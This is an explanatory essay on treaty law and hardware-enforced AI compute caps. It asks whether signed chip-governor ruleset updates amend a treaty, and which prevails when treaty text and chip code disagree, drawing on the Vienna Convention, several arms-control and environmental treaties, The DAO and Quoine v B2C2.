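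Verification agreements can also collapse more suddenly, since both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for dangerous work. In the model, this extra danger makes cheating less attractive, but it would make a collapse worse. Enforcement would be the better choice if breaking the rules for a few hours could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie did not consider that plausible in 2025.

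The binding commitments described earlier are a compromise between the two. If they lasted three months, each bloc could renew its own without anyone else's signature. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing well before the old commitment expires, so that the others would have some warning if a bloc failed to renew. The blocs could also take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither had to take a large risk first. If one side escaped its commitment, the other would be bound for at most three more months.

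## Does signing a chip update amend the treaty?

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP, and every approver signs a ruleset with a cap of 10^24. The treaty's text would still allow a run of 5×10^24 FLOP, but no governed chip would finish it. Treaty law determines whether signing the ruleset also changed the states' obligations to one another.

### How treaties normally change

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted and states adopted in 1969. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

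Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 covers treaties with more than two parties and applies unless the treaty has its own procedure. Every party must receive the proposal and may join the negotiations, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. If ten states have a cap of 10^25 and eight of them amend it to 10^24, the lower cap applies among the eight, while the old cap still applies between any of the eight and either of the other two.

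Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some of the parties change a treaty among themselves, as long as they don't harm the others' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. Two states could agree on a stricter cap for each other. They could not agree to let each other train models with up to 10^26 operations, because the rest joined on the understanding that nobody would. According to *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a chapter in a legal commentary, lawyers call a change meant for all parties an amendment and a change among only some of them a modification, but find the two hard to tell apart in practice.

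Rulesets don't fit this pattern well. A state can owe different caps to different neighbours, but its chips can apply only one cap to a given run. If five of seven approvers can pass an update, the chips of the two that refused must either apply the new cap or stop working when the old ruleset expires.

A digital signature on an update file could count as a state's consent to an amendment if the treaty said so, because Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states express consent by any means they have agreed on. Without such a clause, the signature would prove only that somebody had authorised the file.

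### Four things an update might be

| Legal character | Test case | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | A bug fix, so that a missing FLOP figure no longer lets a run through | Whoever the treaty puts in charge of the software |
| Adjustment under a delegated power | Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24, where the treaty allows any value from 10^23 to 10^26 | The body or majority that the treaty names |
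| Agreed interpretation | Treating a paused and resumed run as one run | All parties, though some may agree by silence |
| Amendment | Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24, where the treaty itself fixes the number | Every state that the change is to bind, often after ratification |

Whether a new cap is an adjustment or an amendment depends on what the treaty delegates. Changing what counts as "training" is harder to classify. A resumed run fits the MIRI draft's definition of training, so the parties could agree to count it with the original run. Generating synthetic data does not fit that definition, so an update that counted it as training would probably go beyond interpreting the treaty.

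*Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (UN General Assembly, 2019) sets out 13 conclusions, completed by the International Law Commission in 2018, that partly concern the line between interpreting a treaty and amending it. They build on Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. The commission presumes that parties who agree on something while applying a treaty mean to interpret it, not amend it, which would help a government that wanted to avoid a ratification debate. But it found no general recognition that practice alone can amend a treaty.

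Even a bug fix can be contentious. In the earlier example of repeated calculations, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP took 1.5×10^25. If an update made the counter include repeated work that it had missed, a run declared as 8×10^24 FLOP would register as 1.2×10^25 and exceed the cap. The developer would complain that the cap had fallen by a third, even though engineers would call the update a correction. If the annex doesn't cover repeated calculations, the people who approve the update are in effect interpreting the annex.

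Approvers who don't want to settle the treaty's meaning can say so. In the commission's view, parties take no position on a treaty's interpretation when they merely agree on a practical arrangement or agree not to apply the treaty for a time.

### How existing treaties change their details

Several treaties let the parties change technical details without a full amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in annexes. Under its *Article XV Amendments*, a state can propose a technical or administrative change to an annex, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after they receive notice, so the process takes about a year. If any state objects, the conference of all parties decides at its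 next session, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, and a state that loses the vote cannot opt out.

The parties first used this procedure to extend the list of the most strictly controlled chemicals after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) documents the steps. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two new families of chemicals on 16 October 2018. The council recommended them on 14 January 2019, but one state objected. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions, which also met an objection, and it revised them after talks with the other three governments. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019.

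The changes took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection, they could have taken effect by about mid-October 2019. The Canadian record lists 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, although under Article XV changes take effect for all parties at the same time.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, treats changes to existing limits differently from changes in scope. Its parties can "adjust" how fast they cut substances it already controls. If they cannot reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Adjustments bind every party, including dissenters, though the parties have so far adopted them by consensus. Adding a new group of substances requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons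 this way in 2016, and the United States ratified the change in 2022. In a compute treaty, a lower training cap would resemble an adjustment, while a first limit on inference would resemble the 2016 amendment.

The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, changes technical rules by tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the governments voting can adopt a technical change to the main convention on safety at sea. The change then takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. A single government that objects exempts only itself. An earlier version of the convention required two-thirds of the parties to accept each change explicitly, and the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect.

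New START, the American–Russian nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, had a joint commission that could change the treaty's protocol without ratification, but only if both sides agreed and the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The commission stopped meeting after Russia postponed a session in November 2022, so this faster procedure was available only while the two governments were cooperating.

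| Procedure | Vote | Usual wait after approval | Can a state opt out? | Three-month rulesets that expire in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons annexes | No objection, or a conference vote | 6 months | No | 2 |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus, or two-thirds with both groups | 6 months | No | 2 |
| Safety at sea, technical rules | Two-thirds | 18 to 30 months | Yes | 6 to 10 |
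| Whaling Schedule | Three-quarters | 3 months | Yes | 1 |
| New START commission | Both states | None fixed | Each state had a veto | None fixed |

Only the whaling procedure takes close to three months, the lifetime that Aarne and Petrie suggest for rulesets. If algorithmic efficiency grew 6× a year and a compute cap took as long to revise as the 2019 chemicals list, the cap would be about 19 times too loose by the time the new number took effect.

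Some of the delay in these treaties gives shipowners time to refit vessels and factories time to change what they make. A lower compute cap needs no new equipment, so a compute treaty could shorten that part of the delay. Governments would still need time to examine and negotiate a proposal.

### Can an update bind a state that refused to sign?

If five of seven approvers sign a lower cap, the two that refused can point to Article 40, under which an amendment doesn't bind a state that doesn't join it. The five might reply that they were only interpreting the treaty. The International Court of Justice considered a similar argument in 2014, in Australia's case against Japan over whaling in the Antarctic.

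The whaling convention allows governments to license the killing of whales for scientific research. Australia argued that a licence was valid only if researchers had no non-lethal method. It relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, in which all the parties sit, and argued that these were a later agreement on the convention's meaning. The court rejected this argument because many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed to the bench for the case, agreed on this point. She noted in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth* that most resolutions on such licences had attracted negative votes, so they could not serve as evidence of the parties' agreement.

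The resolutions that everyone had approved did not support Australia's reading either, because they asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible but did not prohibit lethal ones. Still, the court held that the parties had a duty to cooperate with the commission and should give its recommendations due regard. By analogy, a state that refused to sign an update might still have to show that it had considered the reasons for the update.

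The five signers would have a much better case if the treaty had given them the power to change the cap. The whaling convention does this for its Schedule, which contains catch limits and closed seasons. A three-quarters majority of votes cast can change the Schedule, and the change binds every member except those that object, which stay exempt until they withdraw the objection. Norway still hunts whales commercially under an objection to the 1982 ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol don't let dissenters opt out this way. In all three, a majority can bind a reluctant state because that state accepted the procedure when it joined.

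A harder case is a treaty that says only that "chips shall accept updates signed by five of seven approvers". The five could argue that this clause would have little point if a state could cancel an update's legal effect by refusing it. The two could answer that the clause regulates software, and that states which want a majority to be able to change their obligations say so explicitly and set limits. The second argument seems stronger. The Whaling Commission could both amend the Schedule and pass resolutions, and the court did not treat its resolutions as binding just because it could also make binding changes. If the two states are right, the new ruleset stops runs that are lawful for them, and they could accuse the five of breaching the treaty.

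Even a unanimous update might not be an agreement between the parties, because the approvers could be only a few of them. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would at first sit on the council that can veto changes. The other members would also have to accept an interpretation, but their silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, according to the conclusions set out by the UN General Assembly. A state that installed a new ruleset on all its chips and did not protest for two years might therefore have accepted the ruleset's definitions.

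A state that installed the update could reply that this is weak evidence of agreement, since its chips would otherwise have locked down. If private companies installed it on their own initiative, their conduct would not count as state practice. The safest way for a government to preserve its position would be to publish an objection every time. A threshold signature would make these disputes worse, because it does not reveal which key holders signed.

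When all parties agree, their later decisions can change how a treaty is interpreted. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court treated 1.5°C as the primary goal in a July 2025 advisory opinion, relying on decisions by the parties' conferences in 2021 and 2023 as agreements about the treaty's meaning. The parties had therefore tightened a number without amending the text. But both figures were already in the Paris Agreement, so the opinion gives limited support for using later decisions to lower a cap to 10^24 FLOP when the treaty mentions only 10^25.

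### Consent at home

Whether an update counts as an amendment also determines whether a legislature gets to examine it. In Britain, the government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The law exempts decisions made under a treaty unless they amend or replace it. A delegated adjustment of the cap would therefore skip this step, while an amendment would have to wait at least a month, and much longer over the summer recess. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and amendments follow similar procedures.

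In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, and the Senate has guarded that power when treaties could change later. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against. Once every state that voted for the amendment has ratified it, it binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it required an American representative to attend and vote on every proposed amendment, and required the President to submit any adopted amendment to the Senate. When it approved New START, it required the President to consult the leaders of its Foreign Relations Committee on whether certain proposals to the treaty's joint commission would amount to amendments.

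The Senate has also limited reinterpretation. In 1985, the Reagan administration reinterpreted a 1972 missile defence treaty to allow tests that many senators thought it banned. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it required the United States to get Senate consent or pass a new law before departing from the understanding of the treaty that the Senate shared with the President. If the Senate attached the same condition to a compute treaty, an American official could not justify signing an update that redefined "training" by calling the change an interpretation.

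American courts may not enforce such updates either. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide as binding domestic law, out of concern that doing so would mean Congress had handed lawmaking to an international body. If a chip stopped a developer's run, the developer could make a similar argument against the American government, at least where the government had required companies to install the ruleset.

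Some countries consent to treaty changes in advance. Kiribati's 2006 chemical weapons law defines the Chemical Weapons Convention to include any later changes to it or its annexes that become binding on the country. This is convenient for a small legislature, but larger states would probably want to limit what could change. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members write protections into national law, or even their constitutions, so that governments use the chips only against genuine threats to international security. Such a law could also forbid officials from signing chip updates outside an agreed range.

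### Who may hold the key

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty for their country without special authorisation. Other officials normally need a document called full powers. Under Article 8, if someone without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

A technical agency would probably hold the signing key, and its director is not on that list. This hardly matters if the update only implements the treaty. If the update amends the treaty, the chips might install it even though the signature had no legal effect, because a governor can check which key signed the update but not whether the person using the key had the authority to amend the treaty.

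States could deposit full powers for each key in advance, stating which kinds of update the key may sign. The foreign ministry might hold the key for changing the list of approvers, and the technical agency the key for setting new limits. Each government should notify the others of these restrictions before its keys are used. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state usually can't escape an agreement because its representative ignored a specific restriction, unless it had already told the other negotiating states about that restriction.

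### Writing the delegation

The simplest way to avoid repeated ratification is for legislatures to approve the rule for changing the limit along with the treaty. If the treaty set a cap of 10^25 FLOP that fell by a factor of six each year, the cap would reach 10^24 after about 15 months without any state having to consent again. The only adjustments would be corrections to this schedule, which the treaty could restrict to a range of, say, 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP.

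The whaling convention is a useful model for limiting this power. It lists the subjects that the Schedule may regulate and requires changes to rest on scientific findings. The court added in 2014 that amendments to the Schedule cannot alter the convention's object and purpose. A compute treaty could similarly let approvers change the cap and the error margin, but require an ordinary amendment to limit a new activity, change the list of approvers or create a power to shut down one state's chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes its rules on challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice, from the simplified procedure.

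Each update should come with a published explanation, much as the head of the chemical weapons organisation evaluates every proposed change to an annex. The explanation could state which article authorises the update and whether the signers mean it as implementation, adjustment or interpretation. If the same signatures covered both the explanation and the code, no government could later claim to have agreed to only one of them. Under the conclusions on treaty interpretation, clear and specific agreements carry more weight. Code is specific, but few diplomats or judges could understand it without the explanation.

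An objection period would have to fit into the quarter. The technical body could publish a draft in the first week, take objections until the end of the sixth and collect signatures by the end of the eighth, leaving five weeks for installation. An objection could send the proposal to a conference of all parties, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the chips kept the current ruleset. States might then object simply to gain time. They would gain less by delaying if the treaty text set a schedule of falling limits and a deadline for the conference's decision.

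Security fixes could not wait six weeks, and publishing the reasons for a fix would reveal the flaw to attackers. The treaty could let approvers sign a fix immediately after a confidential review, with a full explanation to follow once most chips had installed it. To stop anyone from passing off a new rule as a repair, the fix could lapse after 90 days unless the approvers confirmed it through the ordinary procedure.

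## Which prevails when the treaty text and the chip's code disagree?

Suppose a treaty and its ruleset both cap the training of an AI model at 10^25 FLOP, and a climate institute starts a simulation that needs 2×10^25 FLOP. The treaty doesn't restrict simulations, but the ruleset counts any long series of matrix multiplications across thousands of chips as training. The governors therefore stop the simulation halfway, after about 2.9 days on a 100,000-chip cluster like the one in the earlier examples.

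In the reverse case, a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP, three times the cap, using a new method that the ruleset doesn't classify as training. The governors return "compliant" and the run finishes in less than nine days.

Every signature on the ruleset is valid, and the chips run it exactly as written, but the parties still have to decide whether the institute had a right to finish and whether the developer's government has broken the treaty.

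### How text and code come apart

The simplest cause of a disagreement is a bug, such as a missing FLOP figure that makes a rule fail. A programmer can also code a term too narrowly. Most training today passes data forward through a model and then calculates corrections backward, so a ruleset might identify training by the backward step. A method without that step would escape the cap, even though diplomats would consider it training.

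Some cases are hard because nobody foresaw them. A climate model can contain a small neural network that learns while the simulation runs. If 1% of the computation trains that network, the training takes 2×10^23 FLOP, far below the cap. If the rest of the simulation also counts because it produces the network's training data, the total is twice the cap. The treaty's text does not settle which count applies, but the chip's code will still classify the run as under or over the cap.

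The code can also differ between chips. During an update, half of a cluster might run version 7, which ignores repeated calculations, while the other half runs version 8, which counts them.

Aarne and Petrie expect gaps between the treaty text and the chip's code. They think governors would need patches to keep implementing the spirit of rules the parties had already agreed on, even if nobody wanted new rules. They also doubt that a chip could detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

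### If the text governs

The treaty text prevails unless the treaty makes the code authoritative. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, a version that the parties did not adopt as authentic counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Otherwise, the code is a tool for applying the treaty and at most evidence of what the parties meant.

Article 31(1) requires reading a treaty in good faith and giving its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A climate simulation is not "training an AI model" in any ordinary sense, so the governors were wrong to stop it. The developer's method is training, whatever the chips reported, so a government that promised not to permit such runs has broken its promise.

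This is probably the result most negotiators would want, but it is hard on a developer who relied honestly on the chip's output. It is also not guaranteed, because states can let a technical document displace the text. In 1904 France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that part of their border would follow a watershed. Siam left the mapping to French officers, whose map put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put it on the Thai side. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia. Siam had received the map and raised no objection for decades, so the map prevailed wherever it differed from the treaty's wording.

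A ruleset resembles that map, since specialists draw it up and other governments may accept it without checking the details.

### If the code governs

Negotiators might prefer to make the code decisive, because every approver's engineers would have examined the same file and no government could later claim its own interpretation of "training". Under that rule, the climate institute would have no grounds for complaint, and the developer would have done nothing wrong. The other parties could only improve the ruleset for the future.

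In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO gave its code precedence over written descriptions of the fund. It was a set of smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically when their conditions are met, and it ran on Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). *Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues 2018) reports that the fund raised about $150 million. Its terms stated that any description was merely educational and that in a conflict "The DAO's code controls".

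Members who disagreed with the majority could split off and take their share. But the program paid them before it reduced their balance, so a member could request the same money repeatedly. On 17 June 2016, five days after one of the project's backers announced that the code contained this type of bug, somebody used it to take about $50 million. An open letter, supposedly from that person, called the repeated payments a feature and cited the fund's own terms as proof that the money was rightfully theirs.

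The fund's founders had no contractual way to reverse the payments. But the code also prevented the attacker from withdrawing the money immediately, as Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) pointed out the same day. Fortune (2016) reported that friendly hackers recovered part of the money by, in effect, stealing it back. The remaining option was to rewrite the ledger. Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make that decision, and that no choice was the right one.

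On 20 July a software change moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, out of the accounts of both the attacker and the friendly hackers, so that the fund's members could reclaim it. Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* reports that about 85% of the miners, who ran the computers that maintained the ledger, adopted the change at the time. The rest could keep the old ledger, where the payments still stood. Its supporters, who called it Ethereum Classic, declared that the blockchain represented "absolute truth". Two versions of the ledger have existed ever since.

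Most Ethereum participants abandoned the principle that the code controls less than five weeks after the 2016 DAO theft. States that lost something more important than money would probably abandon it too, and those that refused would keep their chips on the old rules. A treaty would also have a problem that Ethereum didn't, because software can reverse a ledger entry but can't take back a trained model that people have already copied.

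Rodrigues explains why arrangements fail when the code is the whole agreement and runs by itself. All contracts have gaps, and courts normally fill them after something unexpected happens. With such code, a court can intervene only through identifiable people connected with it. A treaty has identifiable parties, so a tribunal could rule against a government, but the ruling would not change any chip until enough approvers had signed an update.

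If the code prevailed, the treaty would also not cover anything the code can't check. A run that the treaty text prohibits would break no rule if it used chips without governors. If a cluster mixed versions 7 and 8 of the code, the same job could be both lawful and unlawful, unless the treaty specified one version.

Most legal work on "rules as code", the practice of publishing official rules in a form that computers can run, does not treat the code as the final authority. A 2021 report from New Zealand recommended treating coded legislation as an interpretation of the law. The same year, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised parties whose contracts combine ordinary language and code to state which prevails. For terms that exist only in code, the Commission proposed asking what they would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. A treaty tribunal could use that test, but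 its judges would need expert help.

In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University reported that language models could help turn American welfare rules into code, although people still had to check the results. If agencies can produce coded versions easily, more of them could conflict with the text and with each other. An American court ruling that year showed how little there is to enforce without a written text. A trader had taken about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform, by driving up the price of a token and borrowing against it. The judge overturned his convictions, partly because the platform had no written rules against what he did.

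### If both are authentic

A treaty could instead give the text and the code equal status, as many treaties do with versions in several languages. According to *Article 33. Interpretation of treaties authenticated in two or more languages*, a chapter in a legal commentary, material differences between the versions may surface only some time after the states conclude the treaty. Bugs in the chip's code may also surface only after that point.

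Under Article 33, a term is presumed to have the same meaning in every authentic version. If a difference remains after ordinary interpretation, the reader must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions in light of the treaty's object and purpose. In 2001 the International Court of Justice had to decide whether its own interim orders were binding. The English version of its statute referred to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French verb meant "must". The court held that the orders were binding, because they could not otherwise serve their purpose of protecting the parties' rights until judgment.

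Looking for common ground between the text and the code works less well when one permits what the other forbids. If a tribunal treated a run as prohibited only when both prohibited it, the climate institute's simulation could continue, but the developer's run would also be lawful. If the tribunal instead required both to permit a run, it would stop the simulation and the developer's run. It could tell the two cases apart only by the treaty's purpose. A cap meant to prevent dangerous AI should cover the developer's new training method but not a climate simulation, which is the same result as if the text governed.

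| Position | Simulation that the code blocks | Training run that the code permits | Simulation with a learning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text governs | Lawful, and the block was an error | Breach by the developer's government | Unclear |
| Code governs | Prohibited | Lawful until the code changes | Whatever the code returns |
| Both authentic | Lawful, because of the treaty's purpose | Breach, because of the treaty's purpose | The code can help to settle an unclear text |

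Equal status therefore makes the most difference in the last column. A tribunal would have good reason to read the text as counting only the network's own training if it were sure that the approvers had coded the rule that way deliberately and not by mistake.

Negotiators might also give the code equal status with the treaty text without having read it. Mexico and Slovakia negotiated a 2007 investment treaty in English and then adopted Spanish and Slovak versions as authentic, although nobody on the Slovak side spoke Spanish and nobody on the Mexican side spoke Slovak. Any differences between those versions would come from the translators, just as any differences between the treaty text and the code would come from the programmers.

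### Mistakes and their correction

A government surprised by how its chips behave might claim that it agreed to the ruleset by mistake. National courts have begun to deal with similar claims. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), between a cryptocurrency exchange, Quoine, and a company that traded on it, B2C2.

B2C2's trading software needed a price to work from, so its programmer included a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether for when the exchange, Quoine, had too few orders. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update a program that supplied most of the exchange's orders, and those orders stopped. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about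 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and both had worked as their programmers intended. The customers were mistaken about how the exchange would behave, but not about the terms of the trades. The majority decided whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when he wrote the software and what he or the company learned before the trades. They found that he had included the price mainly to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen these events.

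Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major" database breakdown. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He thought it fair to undo the trades because nobody else had yet relied on them.

Under the majority's approach, the developer in the treaty example would be safe if it had used its new method in good faith, but not if it had designed the method to evade the classifier. Mance's test is closer to good faith under Article 31. Anyone who knew that the chips had allowed a run at three times the cap would see that something had gone wrong. Neither opinion binds states, but a treaty could adopt either test.

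Treaty law's rules on error would seldom help here. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention, a state can invalidate its consent to a treaty if it was mistaken about a fact that was an essential basis of that consent. It loses this right if it contributed to the mistake or had reason to suspect one. Every government knows that software has bugs, and the approvers would have had a chance to inspect this software. Cancelling a state's consent to the treaty is also too drastic a remedy for a faulty classifier.

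Under Article 48, errors only of wording are handled by Article 79, which fits much better. Once the states agree that a text contains an error, they can correct it without concluding a new treaty. If the treaty has a depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the official copy), the depositary proposes the correction and sets a deadline for objections. The same procedure covers mismatches between language versions, so it would suit a ruleset with authentic status.

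Corrections under Article 79 normally apply from the beginning. This would help the climate institute, because the block would have been wrong all along. But if the code were authentic, a correction could also make a developer's finished run unlawful. Article 79 lets states decide otherwise, so a compute treaty could apply corrections from the beginning when they permit more, and only from the date they are made when they prohibit more.

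### What the chips do in the meantime

A governor can stop a job within a fraction of a second, while a tribunal might need months to decide whether the governor should have stopped it. The forbidden run would finish in nine days. In practice, the chips' default behavior therefore settles most disputes, at least for a while.

If a treaty only requires verification, people can object before anything happens. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip owner could refuse an illegal demand for verification. An owner whose chips have already stopped has no comparable choice.

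The best default depends on the costs of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a doubtful job is really prohibited, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a lawful job, and *H* the harm from wrongly permitting a prohibited one. Blocking is the better choice if

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a wrong permission does 99 times as much harm (*H*) as a wrong block (*B*), the chips should stop any job with more than a 1% chance of being prohibited. A simulation that the institute had announced in advance might fall below that threshold. Nobody can estimate *H* well, and rival states would disagree about it, but the threshold also depends on *B*. If governors saved a job before stopping it so it could resume later, wrong blocks would do less harm and states could tolerate a stricter default.

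### Clauses that would help

Article 33 lets states choose in advance which version prevails, so the most useful remedy, a precedence clause, is also the easiest. The clause could provide that the text prevails over the ruleset, that chips keep applying the ruleset until the parties correct it, and that a chip's result does not determine whether a state has complied.

It should also protect developers who relied on a verdict in good faith, perhaps only if they lock up the resulting model. Anyone who discovers a gap should have to report it, because otherwise the first person to find it could profit by keeping quiet.

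The clause has to be in the treaty itself. Quoine had a notice on its website saying it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that nothing in the contract, which described filled orders as irreversible, let it do so.

A published specification, with the agreed test cases attached, would leave fewer disagreements for the clause to resolve. Lawyers could check it against the treaty, and engineers could check the code against it. The treaty could rank the specification below its own text and above the code. Catala, a programming language that French researchers designed for tax and benefits law, makes such comparisons easier because programmers write each piece of code beside the legal passage it implements.

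For urgent cases, the parties could sign a temporary override. The institute's override might name the exact program by its hash, list the chips it covers, allow up to 3×10^25 FLOP and expire after two weeks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence to keep a chip running could require a signature from only one of several major states, so the chip would shut down only if all of them refused. That rule would be too lax for an override, since a government could approve its own prohibited run. Requiring two signatures, at least one from a rival bloc, would be safer.

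An override could also stop a run that the code wrongly permits, but the power to stop one named run is a kill switch. This kind of override should need more signatures than one that unblocks a job, and it should expire within days unless a tribunal confirms it.

A holding period might be less threatening. Governors could keep the weights of any newly trained large model encrypted for, say, 14 days while the other parties reviewed how the training run had passed the governors' checks. The DAO's code delayed the attacker's withdrawal in a similar way. Aarne and Petrie consider a related rule, under which a chip would not let anyone deploy a model until its owner had shared it with other states. They warn that this would be hard to build without a trusted third party, and the same may be true of a holding period.

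Finally, the treaty could compensate owners for wrongful blocks. If the institute's 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks, it would lose 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the approvers contributed to the compensation fund, they would have a reason to test rulesets carefully. Compensation would also tempt operators to provoke blocks, so it should probably cover costs but not lost profits. To claim, an owner would have to show what the blocked job was. A climate institute could easily do that, but a weapons laboratory might forgo the money to keep its work secret.
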